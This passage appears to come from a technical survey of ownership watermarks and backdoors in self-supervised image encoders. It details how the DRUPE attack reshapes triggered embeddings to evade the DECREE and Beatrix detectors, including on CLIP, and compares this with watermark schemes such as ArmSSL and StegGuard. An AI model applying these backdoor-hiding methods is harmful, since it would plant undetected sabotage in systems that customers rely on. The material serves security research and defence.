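Customers who scan encoders with DECREE before buying would reject those watermarked with SSL-WM or SSLGuard. ArmSSL mostly avoids this problem, but Jiang and colleagues based one of its two hiding losses on an idea from work on attacks. *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) described DRUPE, an attack that hides triggered pictures among clean ones.

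DRUPE has the same aim as BadEncoder but makes two main changes. It reduces the sliced Wasserstein distance between triggered and clean embeddings, so that the triggered ones no longer fall outside the normal range. It also spreads the triggered embeddings over the region the chosen class occupies, which it estimates from a few reference images. A further constraint keeps the clean embeddings as tightly grouped as before, because the encoder could otherwise reduce the distance by moving them.

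ArmSSL uses the same distance as DRUPE but spreads its triggered images over many clusters. DRUPE keeps its triggered images within one class because the attacker needs them to receive a particular label.

Tao and colleagues compared DRUPE with BadEncoder on nine combinations of pretraining data and downstream task. The first four rows of the table are averages over these combinations. The last two rows come from separate tests on encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10.

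| Measure | BadEncoder | DRUPE |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered pictures given the attacker's label | 99.0% | 97.7% |
| Accuracy on clean pictures | 81.3% | 80.5% |
| Average cosine between triggered pictures | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| Distance between triggered and clean embeddings, relative to the clean spread | 12.27 | 0.77 |
| Backdoored encoders flagged by DECREE | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Triggered pictures caught by Beatrix | 987 of 1,000 | 80 of 1,000 |

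Clean pictures had an average cosine similarity of about 0.3, so DRUPE's triggered pictures were only slightly more alike than ordinary ones. Beatrix, which detects unusual inputs, also wrongly flagged 47 of 1,000 clean pictures, not far below the 80 triggered ones it caught. Ten encoders are a small sample. A scanner that detects 26% of backdoored encoders would miss all ten about one time in 20. But DECREE clearly does much worse on DRUPE than on BadEncoder.

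The attack also worked on CLIP without a trained classifier. After Tao and colleagues fine-tuned its image encoder, CLIP matched 91.4% of triggered STL-10 pictures to the phrase for "truck", and DECREE did not detect the backdoor.

Even a defender who knew that DRUPE had used three reference pictures, and so sorted clean pictures into three groups and ran DECREE on each, would gain only a little. On ten clean and ten backdoored encoders, this gave the right verdict 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy reached 95% when the trigger sent at least 80% of the scanned pictures to the same reference picture, but a defender wouldn't know which pictures those were.

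Training the whole model on the downstream task was more effective, but on STL-10 the attack still succeeded on 48.6% of triggered pictures, down from 96.7%.

Newer scanners detect more backdoors but still miss many. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tested MM-BD, the scanner for classifiers, on traffic-sign classifiers built on DRUPE encoders. In repeated runs, MM-BD detected 4% of these classifiers, and the paper's improved version detected 60%. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) presents an attack that poisons training data. Existing detectors also struggled to find this backdoor, although a defence designed specifically for the attack removed it.

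A scanner that reliably found the DRUPE backdoor might also find the ArmSSL watermark, because both disguise triggered images in a similar way. Customers would benefit from such a scanner, but thieves could also use it to find and attack the watermark. For now, a customer who relies on the DECREE scanner would reject an encoder that an honest owner had watermarked with SSL-WM, but accept one that a saboteur had backdoored with DRUPE.

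### Secrecy, limited effect and disclosure

A secret key prevents outsiders from guessing a hash-derived trigger, but the owner has to use the trigger to check a suspect encoder, and each use exposes it. The owner could plant several triggers and use a different one for each suspect, so that each verification exposes only one. However, every customer's encoder contains all the triggers, so one leaked trigger still works on all of them.

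Ordinary encoders are already easy to fool, as AWEncoder's perturbation showed, so a watermark adds a weakness to a system that was already insecure. That is a better argument, but calculating a perturbation requires some technical skill and the weights of the encoder or a similar one, while anyone with an image editor can use a leaked trigger.

Limiting the watermark's effect helps more. Wu's scheme doesn't let an attacker choose which wrong label the system gives, and ArmSSL targets only one kind of picture. How much this protects a customer depends on the product, so the encoder's owner can't judge it in advance. A shopping app might tolerate random mistakes that would be dangerous in a car.

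Owners could also tell buyers about the watermark. A buyer who knows that one exists can decide whether to accept the risk, but can't block the trigger without knowing what it looks like. Revealing the trigger would let customers filter it out, but it would also let any customer attack the others, or steal the encoder and train it to ignore the trigger.

Giving each customer a separate trigger would avoid part of this problem. The owner could tell each customer their own trigger, and a leak would endanger only that customer. With ArmSSL, this would require only a short additional training run per customer. Separate triggers wouldn't stop a dishonest customer from removing the trigger they were given, and they can't work for an encoder that everyone downloads from the same page.

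### Proofs that leave predictions unharmed

A watermark that the owner reads from labels has to change some of them. Otherwise, a marked and an unmarked classifier would give every picture the same label, and the owner could not tell them apart with any number of queries. *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that labels alone have too little capacity for a robust ownership signal without some loss of accuracy, and proposes reading the model's top few answers instead of only the first.

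The changed labels don't have to harm anyone, though. The classifier watermark of 2018 changes the labels for 100 abstract images that customers are unlikely to send. Encoder watermarks are riskier because their patch works when added to many ordinary pictures. AWEncoder avoids most of this danger because marked encoders barely react to its trigger, but it risks false accusations against robust encoders.

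Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *StegGuard*, leave the encoder completely unchanged. They freeze it and train two small networks around it. The first hides 64 random bits in a picture through faint changes, and the second tries to read those bits from the picture's embedding. Training minimises

$$L = L_{\mathrm{image}} + 0.7 \, L_{\mathrm{secret}}$$

where $L_{\mathrm{image}}$ is the average squared difference between the original and altered pixels, and $L_{\mathrm{secret}}$ is the same for the hidden and recovered bits. The owner then sends altered pictures to a suspect service and counts the wrong bits. In the experiments, about half of the bits were wrong for independent encoders, as with guessing, while copies had far fewer errors.

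This held even when an independent encoder differed from the owner's in only one training setting, such as the batch size. This is probably because separately trained encoders store similar information in different positions of the embedding, so the second network can't read an unfamiliar encoder's embeddings. A surrogate learns to reproduce the owner's embedding values in the same positions, which would explain why StegGuard also recognised surrogates with different architectures.

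The same dependence on positions is a weakness. Ren and colleagues shuffled only 5% of each embedding, and the test still worked. A thief could as easily shuffle all of it, which would probably defeat the test, as it would defeat SSLGuard's decoder. Fine-tuning and heavy pruning also increased the number of wrong bits, although the test still identified the copies. The weakest result, a $p$-value of about 0.01, was for a surrogate of a vision transformer after further training of all its layers.

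StegGuard doesn't put a backdoor in customers' systems, but it requires access to embeddings, so it can't check a classifier that returns only labels. Like other fingerprints, it doesn't establish who owned the encoder first, because a thief with a copy of the encoder can also train StegGuard's two networks for it. To prove earlier ownership, the owner would have to register the networks before releasing the encoder.

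*Explanation as a Watermark* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, changes the model but keeps its answers the same. It puts the message in a *feature attribution*, an estimate of how much each part of an input contributed to the answer. LIME, a common method for obtaining such an estimate, hides different parts of a picture, records how the output changes and fits a weight to each part. Shao and colleagues train the model so that the attribution for trigger samples contains a multi-bit message. They applied the method to image classification and text generation.

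*StealthMark* (2026) uses a similar idea for models that outline structures in medical images. The owner turns the LIME weights into a grid of zeros and ones, which forms a scannable QR code if the watermark is present. This code is more specific evidence than a changed label because it can contain the owner's name.

In exchange, the owner has to send many partly hidden copies of each sample to get one explanation. The method also doesn't transfer directly to encoders, because a label's explanation depends on the downstream classifier as well as the encoder, and the thief trains that classifier after the owner has finished.
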